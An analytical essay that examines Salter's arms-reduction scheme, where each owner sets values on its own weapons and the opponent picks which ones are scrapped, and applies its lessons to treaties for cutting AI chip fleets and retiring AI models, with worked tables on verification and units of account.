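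An honest owner never loses more than 10% by its own estimate, whatever its opponent chooses. The opponent can always reduce the threat by at least 10%, even if the owner sets false values, because it can take a tenth of each type. The point-count plan guaranteed the opponent a 10% reduction only if it rated honestly.

The next table compares 10% cuts under different rules. It includes a cut by count in which the opponent chooses, to show the effect of giving the opponent the choice when the owner hasn't set any values.

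| Rule | What goes | Owner's loss | Fall in threat | Threat removed per 1% lost by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, owner picks | 30 Zs | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Count, random draw (average) | 10 of each type | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Count, opponent picks | 30 Xs | 15% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Point-count, honest ratings | 16.7 Xs | 8.3% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Salter, honest prices | 20 Xs | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |

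The last three rules differ only in how many Xs they remove, so they all take away the same amount of threat per unit of value the owner loses. A point-count cut of 12% would also have removed 20 Xs. For this force, then, the choice between Salter's plan and the point-count plan has less effect on which weapons are eliminated than on who has to reveal its values and who bears the risk of a false list.

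After seven 10% cuts under Salter's rule, the owner would keep 48% of its original value and the threat would fall to 38%. Seven cuts under the point-count plan left the owner with 57% of its value and the threat at 48%.

The advantage of Salter's proposal depends on the two sides valuing weapons differently. If the opponent rated the three groups 50, 30 and 20, as the owner does, a 10% step would reduce both the arsenal's value to the owner and its threat to the opponent by 10%. Salter thought such identical ratings would be extraordinary.

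### False prices

An owner might overstate the value of its best weapons to protect them. Since the values have to add up to 100, it must then understate the value of something else. Salter regarded this as legitimate but warned that the owner could lose good weapons whose value it had understated.

| Prices for Xs, Ys and Zs | What the opponent takes | Owner's loss | Fall in threat |
|---|---|---|---|
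| 50, 30, 20 (honest) | 20 Xs | 10% | 12% |
| 60, 24, 16 | 41.7 Ys | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 55, 30, 15 | 18.2 Xs | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 59, 30.5, 10.5 | 16.9 Xs | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| 61, 29.5, 9.5 | 100 Zs and 1.7 Ys | 20.5% | 10.5% |

If the owner declares values of 60%, 24% and 16% for the X, Y and Z groups, it keeps every X. But each Y now counts for only 0.24%, so the opponent takes about 42 of them. The owner loses 12.5% of its force's actual value instead of 10%, and the opponent does slightly better than it would have with honest values. If the owner exaggerated further, putting 98% on the Xs and 1% on each of the other groups, the opponent could take every Y and every Z and still have enough left for eight Xs. The owner would then lose 54% of its force's actual value instead of 10%.

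An owner that knows its opponent's ratings can do better by setting values close to them. At 59, 30.5 and 10.5, the Xs still give the opponent the most per point of assigned value, but only by a little, so the opponent gets fewer of them. If the owner could match the ratings almost exactly, it would give up 16.7 Xs and lose 8.3%, the same result as an honest point-count cut. Likewise, a perfect liar under the point-count plan reached Salter's honest result of 20 Xs. In both plans, the side that chooses does better than its guarantee because the other side has revealed its values, unless the other side can guess the choice.

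But guessing is risky. If the owner sets the values at 61, 29.5 and 9.5, the Zs become the opponent's best choice and the owner loses 20.5%. If the owner thought a guess could end only in a loss of 8.5% or 20.5%, it would need to be about 87% sure of the smaller loss to prefer guessing to setting honest values.

Salter's small rounds would let the owner experiment with less at stake. If it made the same mistake in a 1% round, it would lose about 2% instead of 1%, and it would learn something about how its opponent rates Xs and Zs. After enough rounds, the owner could probably set values quite accurately. The opponent could mislead it by choosing Ys instead of Xs, but would give up a sixth of the reduction each time. Even if the owner learned the ratings perfectly, it couldn't push the opponent's gain below the guaranteed percentage.

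### Admitting new weapons

The point-count plan called for a freeze on new weapons. Salter instead let an owner add weapons if it declared a value for them. The opponent could then remove items of the same total value from any part of the owner's force, including the new weapons.

This rule prevents declared additions from increasing the threat, because the opponent can always choose to remove the new weapons. To keep them, the owner has to assign them a value high enough that the opponent would rather remove something else.

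Suppose the owner in the example adds 20 missiles, each worth as much to it as an X, raising the value of its force by 10%. It declares the true values of its old weapons and knows how threatening its opponent finds the new ones. Eliminating an X removes 1.2 points of threat per unit of declared value, so a new missile is safe from elimination only if eliminating it would remove less than that per unit. The table shows the approximate result when the owner declares the lowest value that keeps the new missiles safe.

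| Threat from each new missile | Lowest safe price for all 20 | Old Xs removed | Owner's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a Z | 1.7% | 3.3 | 108.3% |
| Same as an X | 10% | 20 | 100% |
| 1.5 times an X | 15% | 30 | 95% |

The threat ends at its starting level in all three cases. The owner gains if its new missiles are less threatening and loses if they are especially threatening. Salter hoped this would encourage weapons that made their owners feel secure without frightening anyone else. The incentive is much stronger than under the point-count plan, where it was worth only about 0.8% in the first year.

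An owner that didn't know its opponent's ratings might assign the Z-like missiles their full 10%. The opponent would then remove 20 old Xs, the owner's value would return to 100%, and the threat would fall to 90%. The rule doesn't work at all for weapons the owner builds secretly.

### Weapons that depend on one another

Salter's proposal treats a force's value as the sum of the values assigned to its items. This can go badly wrong if some items are useless without others. Suppose the owner's 100 Xs can't find their targets without five radars, and the Xs and radars together make up half the force's actual value. If the owner assigns 5% of the total value to the radars and 45% to the Xs, its opponent can disable that half of the force by removing only the radars, which count as a 5% reduction. If the owner instead assigns the full 50% to the radars, the Xs have an assigned value of zero,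 and its opponent can remove them all without it counting toward the reduction.

The danger is greater under Salter's proposal than under the point-count plan, because the opponent chooses the cuts and would look for weak links such as the radars. An owner making its own cuts would never choose the radars.

The owner could protect itself by offering the items only in packages, each with one radar and 20 Xs. But each package would be worth 10%, ten times the limit for a 1% round. Smaller rounds also limit the damage, because if each radar is valued at 1%, the opponent can take only one before the owner sets the values again and raises those of the other four.

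Spare items cause less trouble. If one radar would be enough for all 100 Xs, the owner could lose four with little harm. It would only need to raise the value of the last one in time.

### Walt's reply and small arsenals

Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, replied to Salter's 1986 article in "Why clever schemes don't work", printed directly after it. Deary quotes Walt's remark that "compared with other armaments, nuclear weapons are small, light, cheap and extremely destructive" to argue that nuclear disarmament wouldn't save much money, but the same properties would cause problems for Salter's plan. A small, light weapon is easy to leave off a list, a cheap one is easy to replace, and a few very destructive ones are dangerous however many others have been eliminated.

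Salter had partial answers to these problems. Spencer quotes his view that if one side suspected cheating, it could stop further reductions until the two sides had resolved the matter. The first cuts would be too small to upset the balance in the meantime. Spencer adds that governments could fund surveillance satellites with some of the money they saved, and that inspectors from neutral countries could help check the eliminations. Deary thought a cheat would gain only a percentage point or two in the early rounds and would badly damage its reputation.

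These answers are convincing for the early rounds but weaker for later ones. Suppose an owner hides weapons worth 2% of its original force. After about 230 rounds of 1% cuts, a tenth of its declared force is left, and the hidden weapons make up 17% of its actual force. Deary accepted that hidden components, plutonium stocks and the knowledge of how to build weapons would make a world without nuclear weapons more dangerous than the existing one. He suggested stopping reductions at a low level if nobody had solved these problems by then.

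At one round a year, as Deary imagined, an honest owner would take 69 years to lose half its value. With monthly rounds, it would take less than six years. By the time half the value was gone, the opponent in the example force would have removed every X and 60% of the threat. Deary considered the slowness the plan's greatest strength, since deterrence would keep working throughout. It also means the plan would do very little for a government that wanted protection soon.

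Small arsenals raise a practical problem too. A country whose only nuclear weapons were on four similar submarines would value each at 25%, so its opponent would have to save credits for 25 rounds to remove one. The country would then lose a quarter of its force at once, whereas Salter intended reductions to be gradual.

### More than two powers

Peter Lewis extended Salter's idea to many countries. In his example, 100 nations or alliances each divide their forces into 10,000 packages. Each participant chooses one package from every other participant, so each loses 99, or just under 1%. They choose one after another so that no two pick the same package, and the order changes between rounds.

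The arithmetic works, but a country with 200 tanks and a few dozen aircraft couldn't make 10,000 sensible packages. Most participants would also have no particular reason to fear any given owner. They might choose carelessly, or help a friendly government by taking its worst equipment. The threat to the countries that did fear the owner could then fall much less than in the two-sided version.

Lewis also wanted to keep each participant's minimum forces out of the bargaining. Negotiators would have to agree on those minimums first, which would bring back some of the comparisons that Salter had tried to avoid. If an owner could decide which weapons made up its minimum, it could put its Xs there and leave its opponents to choose among the rest.

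Lewis liked that Salter's plan moves arguments about value inside each country. An air force and a navy might both demand high values for their own weapons, but a president could settle the dispute, and both services would trust the president to be on their side. The values could still be wrong. A navy with more political influence might get its submarines overvalued, and the country would then lose other weapons that were undervalued.

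### What the work on disarmament games proves

Computer scientists have since studied the related question of whether two sides that don't trust each other have reason to keep disarming at every step. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) models this as a game with two stages. The players first take turns permanently giving up some of their possible moves. When one of them stops, they play the remaining game.

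In one of their examples, each player can cooperate, defect or make a "painful" move that is bad for both. Both would normally defect and get 1 point each. If the first player gives up defecting, the second could keep that option and defect, but the first would then make the painful move and both would get half a point. The second player therefore gives up defecting too, and both cooperate for 3 points each. Without the painful move, the first player couldn't safely give up defecting first.

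Deng and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether players can reach a given outcome by giving up whole moves, so no known method is fast for every large case. This holds even with only three steps. If players can instead cut back gradually, by limiting how often they make a move or how much they put into it, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives both of them more than they could guarantee themselves without disarming.

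Gradual cuts can fail if both sides know which step is last. Whoever has to take that step may refuse, so the other side may refuse the step before it, and so on. Deng and Conitzer solve this by giving the process a small chance of ending after each step, so that neither side ever knows it is taking the last one.

In *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018), the players give up resources such as weapons instead of moves. In one example, each player has a single weapon that gives its user 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. Neither would scrap the whole weapon, because the other would do better by keeping its own. But if they take turns halving what they have left, each can do at least as well by continuing as by stopping, and both approach zero weapons and zero losses. Such gradual cuts can reach any desirable outcome with any number of players.

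This supports Salter's preference for small steps, though it doesn't show that his selection rule is best. For two players, the same paper gives a way to reach an agreed end point in the fewest rounds. Among weapons that help their owner and hurt the opponent, each owner first gives up those that benefit it most relative to the harm they do the opponent. In the example force those are the Zs, whereas Salter's opponent would start with the Xs. Each owner keeps the more harmful weapons until last because the threat of using them gives the other side a reason to keep disarming. Removing the most threatening weapons first may make people safer sooner, but it gives up that threat early.

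The model is also simpler than real disarmament. In it, an arsenal's value is the sum of its weapons' values, each player sees exactly what the other has given up, and neither can rearm. Deng and Conitzer suggest relaxing all three assumptions in future work.

### Why no treaty has used the method

No known treaty has used Salter's method. Spencer wrote in 1985 that nobody had organised negotiations on these principles, and expected that nobody would until the public demanded a breakthrough. Chalmers proposed another disarmament game in 1991, but the governments that signed START I that year chose ceilings and sublimits.

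The most likely obstacle is that the owner would have to let its adversary choose which weapons to scrap. Even if the owner lost no more than 1% a round by its own valuation, it would have to tell its armed forces that Moscow or Washington had made the selection. In 2002, American officials didn't even want a treaty to fix the types of weapon they could keep.

The owner's list of values would be sensitive because, if honest, it would show an adversary which weapons the owner relied on and, by implication, which it considered unreliable or vulnerable. Revealing this would probably be even more awkward than revealing what it feared about the other side's weapons, as it would under the point-count plan.

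Salter's plan also required a list of every nuclear weapon, including the stored warheads that the START treaties mostly did not cover. START I's sublimit on heavy missiles addressed the weapon that worried U.S. officials most without requiring either side to assign values to its weapons.

Even people who wanted disarmament had other priorities. In *Psychopathology of nuclear war*, Dyer answered Deary's complaint that he had offered no proposal of his own. He cited Salter's article but called first for a moratorium on nuclear tests until governments completed a comprehensive ban. He argued that seismologists could verify a moratorium, so it wouldn't require trust.

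## AI chips: cutting a fleet of mixed generations

As of early December 2026 there seems to be no binding agreement to reduce AI computing power, by Salter's method or any other. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI, but their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to exchange views and to open a channel for reporting incidents. That channel still wasn't operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The supply chain accord is meant to stop theft and smuggling, and doesn't limit the signatories' own chips.

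Three other steps on AI do not require anyone to give up chips. The US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen later that month to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they left this out of their written statements. In December, six American companies promised the White House they would have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

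### What the Scher draft would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until the risks are under control. The treaty would ban training runs (the computing jobs that create AI models) above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²².

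Inspectors can check these limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 989 teraFLOP/s. Owners would have to:

1. Move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days, and let inspectors in.
2. Hand over a register of these clusters, with the location, type, quantity and any serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days.
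3. Give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval.
4. Count broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction.
5. Destroy chips only under supervision, and salvage parts only with permission.

The draft requires consolidation and monitoring but doesn't require owners to hold fewer chips. Three provisions come closest to requiring a reduction. Owners must switch off chips that inspectors can't monitor well enough, factories that inspectors can't track must stop making AI chips, and the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may cap annual production.

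Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips. A country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build them, so others would have much longer to react if it broke the agreement. They decided this wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI services, since they thought inspectors could track the chips. Their judgement depends on the inspectors being allowed to stay, because a party that expelled them would still have every chip, much as Iran still had its stored centrifuges.

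The rules on retired chips would suit a reduction treaty well. Without these rules, an owner could falsely report that 1,000 chips had burnt out and move them to a hidden site. Inspectors could not tell that owner from an honest one that had shredded its chips in private.

### A 40% cut in a fleet of 250,000 chips

Suppose a treaty did require reductions, and an owner held three successive generations of Nvidia chips.

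| | Chips | Performance of one (teraFLOP/s) | Share of fleet's performance | Power of one (watts) | Total power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100,000 | 312 | 13% | 400 | 40 |
| H100 | 100,000 | 989 | 41% | 700 | 70 |
| B200 | 50,000 | 2,250 | 46% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Fleet | 250,000 | | 100% | | 160 |

(The H100's performance is the draft's figure. The rest are Nvidia's nominal ratings, rounded, and versions of each chip vary. All are for "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises figures about twice as high for calculations that skip some of the numbers, so a treaty would have to say which it means.)

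The fleet is worth about 245,000 H100s. A 40% cut by count is 100,000 chips, so the owner can scrap every A100 and nothing else. An A100 has about a third of the average chip's performance, and the retained share is

$$R = 1 - 0.4 \times \frac{312}{970} \approx 0.87$$

A 40% cut by performance is a much larger loss for the owner. The owner still scraps all the A100s first, since they use the most electricity for the work they do, but must also scrap about 66,600 H100s, for a total of 166,600 chips, or two thirds of the fleet. The owner keeps all 50,000 B200s, which now supply 77% of the remaining performance.

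Sparing the B200s matters less here than it would under a cut by count. An opponent that worries only about total performance gets the full 40% cut whichever chips the owner eliminates. But if the owner spares the B200s, the remaining 83,400 chips draw only 73 MW, which makes it easier to put them in one place, either to use them together for one very large training run or to hide them.

#### What the owner can do with the spare electricity

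Ignoring cooling, which both old and new chips need, scrapping the A100s frees 40 MW, enough to run 40,000 new B200s. The new chips would supply nearly three times the performance of the A100s they replaced. The fleet would end up at 124% of its original performance, even though the owner had destroyed 40% of its chips under observation.

The stricter cut, 40% by performance, would lead to even more growth. It frees about 87 MW, and an owner that used that power to run B200s would reach 140% of its original performance. An owner short of electricity might well retire its old chips for this reason even without a treaty. An agreement therefore has to specify what the owner must destroy and also limit what it may hold afterwards.

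### Which unit to count in

A ceiling can also fail if it uses the wrong unit. Each row of the next table shows a 40% cut measured in a different unit, with the owner scrapping its oldest chips first. The last column shows what would happen if the owner later replaced all its chips with B200s and stayed under the same ceiling.

| Unit of account | H100s eliminated, besides all the A100s | Performance left | Performance after switching to B200s |
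|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0 | 87% | 139% |
| Power | 34,300 | 73% | 89% |
| Interconnect | 40,000 | 71% | 74% |
| Memory bandwidth | 51,900 | 66% | 65% |
| Performance | 66,600 | 60% | 60% |

(Interconnect is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its neighbours, taken here as 600, 900 and 1,800 gigabytes a second for the three types. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read its own memory, taken as 2, 3.35 and 8 terabytes a second.)

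The owner keeps every B200 in all five cases. Under a ceiling of 150,000 chips, it could replace old chips with new ones, as armies did with tanks under the CFE Treaty, and end up with much more computing power than it started with.

Performance is the best main unit. Scher and colleagues chose it because they think speed matters more than memory or other features. They also give the H100's total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each input. TPP is 15,824 for an H100, 4,992 for an A100 and 36,000 for a B200, so for this fleet it gives the same result as teraFLOP/s. TPP is useful for comparing chips that work at different precisions, because a chip that does twice as many operations on inputs half as long has the same TPP.

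Outsiders can measure **power** use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, though it can't distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation. A cap on power loosens with each chip generation, because new chips do more computation per watt. Power works better as a cross-check on declared chip counts. If the owner declared the 83,400 chips above and its data centres drew far more than 73 MW plus cooling, inspectors would have reason to question the declaration.

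Under the Scher draft, a cluster counts if it has either more performance or more memory than 16 H100s. If only performance counted, an owner could keep 50 A100s together without declaring them, but 17 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each are enough to exceed the memory limit.

**Interconnect** is more useful for limiting what chips do. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running a finished model (inference). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Owners might accept this form of conversion more readily than shredding. But an owner could reverse it with new cables once inspectors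 left, and Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

Some proposals avoid counting the fleet. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) mentions plans that would limit research to less than 20% of computing power. An owner could quickly switch chips back to research, and inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing.

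### Sublimits and selection by the opponent

The rules that the missile treaties and the 1984 proposals used give quite different results for this fleet.

| Rule for a 40% cut | What goes | Performance left |
|---|---|---|
| Count, owner picks | 100,000 A100s | 87% |
| Count, with at most 30,000 B200s | 80,000 A100s and 20,000 B200s | 71% |
| Count, 40% of each type | 40,000 A100s, 40,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s | 60% |
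| Count, opponent picks | 50,000 H100s and 50,000 B200s | 33% |
| Salter, owner prices by memory bandwidth | 100,000 H100s and 4,900 B200s | 55% |

A sublimit on B200s recovers more than half of what a plain count loses. Applying the percentage to each type recovers all of it, with no need to agree on how many A100s equal a B200. But negotiators would need another sublimit for each new generation, and until they agreed on one, the owner could buy as many of the new chips as it liked.

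If the cut were measured by number of chips and the opponent chose which ones to remove, a 40% cut would take away two thirds of the owner's performance, and no owner would agree to that. Salter's method avoids this by measuring the cut in values that the owner assigns to its chips. If both sides valued chips purely by performance, the method would remove exactly 40% of the performance, whichever chips the opponent took.

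The two sides may value chips differently, though. An owner that mainly runs finished models for customers might care most about memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can answer. It would put about 21% of the fleet's value on the A100s, 36% on the H100s and 43% on the B200s. An opponent worried about training would take the chips with the most performance per unit of declared value, starting with all the H100s and then a few B200s. This would cut the fleet's value by 40% on the owner's valuation and its performance by 45%.

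A 40% cut by performance is a point-count plan in which everyone has agreed on the points in advance. The owner that cares about memory bandwidth would meet it by scrapping about 98,100 H100s and keeping its A100s, losing only 35% of its bandwidth. So the assumption that owners always scrap their oldest chips holds for those that worry about electricity, but may not for others.

Opponent selection suits chips better than missiles in one important respect. Nvidia publishes the performance of its chips, so an owner reveals little by assigning them values. Chips of one type are also nearly identical, so the opponent could choose among them by drawing serial numbers.

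The opponent would still need to choose whole servers. Chips come in linked sets, such as servers of eight or racks of 72, and an opponent that could pick single parts might disable a whole cluster by taking its network switches, just as it might take the radars in the earlier example. Location also matters, because an opponent that wanted to prevent large training runs could take B200s from the owner's biggest data centre and not its smaller ones. The owner would presumably want time to move military or commercial work off the chosen machines first.

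### Registering chips and proving which is which

All of these rules require a reliable list of chips. Ansari describes a registry that would track each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and thinks one is feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could record new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, they would have to check the owner's baseline declaration against sales records.

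*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to check that a listed chip is where it should be. The paper is mainly about American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald expect the same methods to help with international agreements.

- **Serial numbers.** An inspector reads the label and compares it with the register. This is cheap, but anyone can move a label. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent real servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.
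- **Cryptographic identity.** Advanced chips contain a secret key from the factory. The inspector sends a number to a powered-on chip, which returns a signature that only that key could produce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and signatures for confirmation. Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody who extracted the key could fake the signature elsewhere.
- **Signal delay.** Servers at known places time how long the chip takes to respond. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. (Ansari gives less than $1 million over several years, citing the same report.)
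- **Random recall.** The owner gets 24 to 48 hours to send in particular chips for examination, which is too short to fetch many of them from another country.

The signature and delay methods work only on chips that are switched on, and the delay method also needs a network connection, so neither works on retired chips stored in a warehouse. Older chips may also lack the necessary security features, so the A100s that an owner most wants to retire could be the hardest to identify.

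### Watching the destruction

The Scher draft leaves the method of destruction to an annex that nobody has written. A workable procedure might go like this:

1. The owner offers a batch of servers, and inspectors find each chip in the register.
2. Staff switch the servers on. Inspectors check the chips' identities and run a short test of speed and memory.
3. Staff remove the chips while inspectors watch, and feed them straight into a shredder that breaks up both the processor and the memory attached to it.
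4. Inspectors examine the debris and issue a certificate, and only then does the chip stop counting.

The test in the second step would catch replicas and show how many of the offered chips had already failed. CFE inspectors had no way to demand a similar test of tanks. An owner could count failed chips towards its cut, but this is probably a minor problem because so few chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example fleet would produce around 1,100 failed chips annually.

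Destroying the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips matters because only three companies make it, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). An owner that salvaged the memory might build new chips with it or sell it to somebody who would.

Most owners would rather sell their old chips than shred them. The Scher draft presumes approval for transfers between parties, which does no harm in a treaty that only monitors chips. In a reduction treaty, however, an owner might transfer 100,000 A100s to an ally and claim the full 40% cut by count, even though their performance, worth about 31,500 H100s, would still exist. NATO members transferred tanks to one another in this way. Negotiators could prevent this by counting transferred chips towards the recipient's ceiling, but the rule would work only if the recipient has a ceiling and is near it.

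### Sampling the fleet that remains

Inspectors don't have to examine every retained chip. If a fraction $f$ of the listed chips is missing or fake and inspectors check $s$ chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^s$$

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the chips are missing. Inspectors should sample each type separately, because if they sample all the types together, the missing 1% could all be B200s. A cut by count leaves 150,000 chips, so 1,500 B200s could be missing, equivalent to about 3,400 H100s. With 300 checks of the B200s alone, inspectors would probably notice if 500 were missing.

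Smaller diversions are much harder to catch this way. Eight B200s are enough to exceed the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. Inspectors would have to check about 15,600 of the 50,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding that eight were missing. They would do better to count the chips once and then use cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed inspectors into the data centres.

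#### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors also have to look for undeclared chips, and the public record is far from complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to a company, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments with inspectors and tax records could surely find more.

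The main obstacle is that hidden sites can be small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, even though their own limit is 16 chips.

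Newer chips make computing power easier to hide. With the same allowance for cooling, a 10 MW site could run about 7,000 B200s, equivalent to 16,000 H100s. The same site filled with A100s would be equivalent to only 5,500 H100s. Four sites just under the limit could therefore hold half of the example owner's B200s.

How much an owner gains by hiding chips depends on whether the cut is measured by chip count or by performance. Suppose the owner leaves 25,000 B200s off its declaration, then cuts what it declared by 40%. If the cut is by count, it keeps 88% of its fleet's true total performance, compared with 87% if it had declared everything. Hiding the B200s gains it almost nothing because it could have kept them legally. If the cut is by performance, it keeps 69% instead of 60%. Performance is the better unit, but it gives the owner more reason to cheat, so negotiators who adopt it should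 expect to spend more on checking that the baseline declaration is complete.

### How often to revise the list

Tanks stayed on the CFE lists for decades, but chips age much faster. In the example, each generation has two to three times the performance of the last. Training methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year.

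If that continued, the 60% of performance left after the cut could produce the same results as the original fleet in

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.6)}{\ln 3} \approx 0.46 \text{ years}$$

or less than six months. The limit for undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods too. They think that monitoring data centres would otherwise stop being enough, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

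Different parts of the list need different timetables. The following would be a reasonable start.

| What to revise | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a new chip type | Before the first delivery | An owner could otherwise buy thousands before they counted |
| Register of chips | Every 90 days | The Scher draft's interval |
| Ceilings, sublimits and the smallest covered cluster | Every six months | At a threefold improvement a year, the computing needed falls by about 40% in six months |
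| Definition of a covered chip | At least once a year | Designers can adapt chips to fall just outside it |

The last interval has some precedent. According to Ansari, the United States first restricted advanced chip exports to China in October 2022 and added a second set of restrictions in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act illustrates the risk of waiting longer. It sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the models it classifies as riskiest, with a procedure for changing the threshold but no automatic formula. Meanwhile, Ansari reports, the computing that developers use to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

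The weights of existing chips should normally stay fixed. If inspectors raised the weight of an H100 because better software made it more useful, an owner at its ceiling would be in violation without having bought anything. It is simpler to lower the ceiling and give everyone the same time to comply. Each weight should also reflect the chip's maximum performance. Otherwise, an owner might slow its B200s to half speed with a software setting, count them at half weight, and restore them later. START I's fixed warhead numbers closed a similar loophole for missiles.

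The Scher draft covers any chips that an owner could configure for AI, if together they exceed the limit. A list of named chip models would be the easiest definition to evade, because a new model would be exempt until someone added it. Counting the whole cluster also prevents a designer from evading the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several weak ones. The definition will cover some computers that have nothing to do with AI, and the draft allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, such as military ones.

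Someone also needs the authority to make these changes. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A government that had just bought many chips of a new model could therefore block a revision that would count against it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing the formula for weights into the treaty, so that a new chip's weight would follow from its measured performance without a vote.

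## AI models and training runs: retirement, deletion and pauses

An owner who deletes an AI model can keep a copy, whereas one who shreds a chip has to buy a replacement. The model is a file of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it to another data centre in under 15 minutes.

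Models also differ from weapons in that a developer with a new model gains little from keeping a weaker one, whereas a second missile can hit a second target. The hardest task the developer can do depends on its best model, and the amount of work it can do depends mostly on how many copies its chips can run.

### Retiring any three of five models

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score per model. It fixed the scale by giving 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Suppose one developer owned five models with the scores of GPT-4 (125.8), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), o1 (142.3), GPT-5 (150) and GPT-6 Astra (167), and promised to retire any three.

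If $s_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $K$ is the set of models that the developer keeps, its frontier capability is

$$F = \max_{i \in K} s_i$$

The developer retires the three weakest models, and $F$ stays at 167. It could retire a fourth and $F$ still wouldn't change.

| Rule | Scores of the models retired | Best score left |
|---|---|---|
| Any three, developer picks | 125.8, 130 and 142.3 | 167 |
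| Any three, random draw (average) | | 153 |
| Any three, opponent picks | 142.3, 150 and 167 | 130 |
| The best model only | 167 | 150 |
| Nothing above 145 | 150 and 167 | 142.3 |

This is worse than anything in the force of 300 items, where an owner that chose its own 10% cut at least reduced the threat by 3%. Here a 60% cut by count achieves nothing, while retiring one model, the right one, costs the developer 17 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has lately risen by 14 or 15 points a year, so that is more than a year's progress. (The earlier formula for the retained share doesn't work for ECI scores. They have no meaningful zero, so there is no sense in adding them up.)

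A ceiling on the ECI alone might also miss a model with a dangerous speciality. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. A model built to find security flaws could be a serious threat even with an unremarkable overall score.

The best model may not be on any public list. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November that some unreleased models surpass everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research, and may never reach the public. A baseline declaration that covered only released models would omit them.

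### Four meanings of retirement

A developer that says it has retired a model may have done any of four things:

1. Withdrawn it from a product. ChatGPT users were due to lose GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, according to remio.ai, a software company.
2. Withdrawn it from the programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses the model. OpenAI plans to do this with GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, eleven months later.
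3. Archived it. The developer stops running the model but keeps the weights.
4. Deleted every copy of the weights.

A model can remain available after its developer withdraws it from the API. OpenAI calls a model shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but says some developers may be able to keep using it by paying for dedicated capacity. Requests to a retired Claude model fail on Anthropic's own platforms. But according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon's Bedrock service and the Google-managed version of Claude set their own retirement dates.

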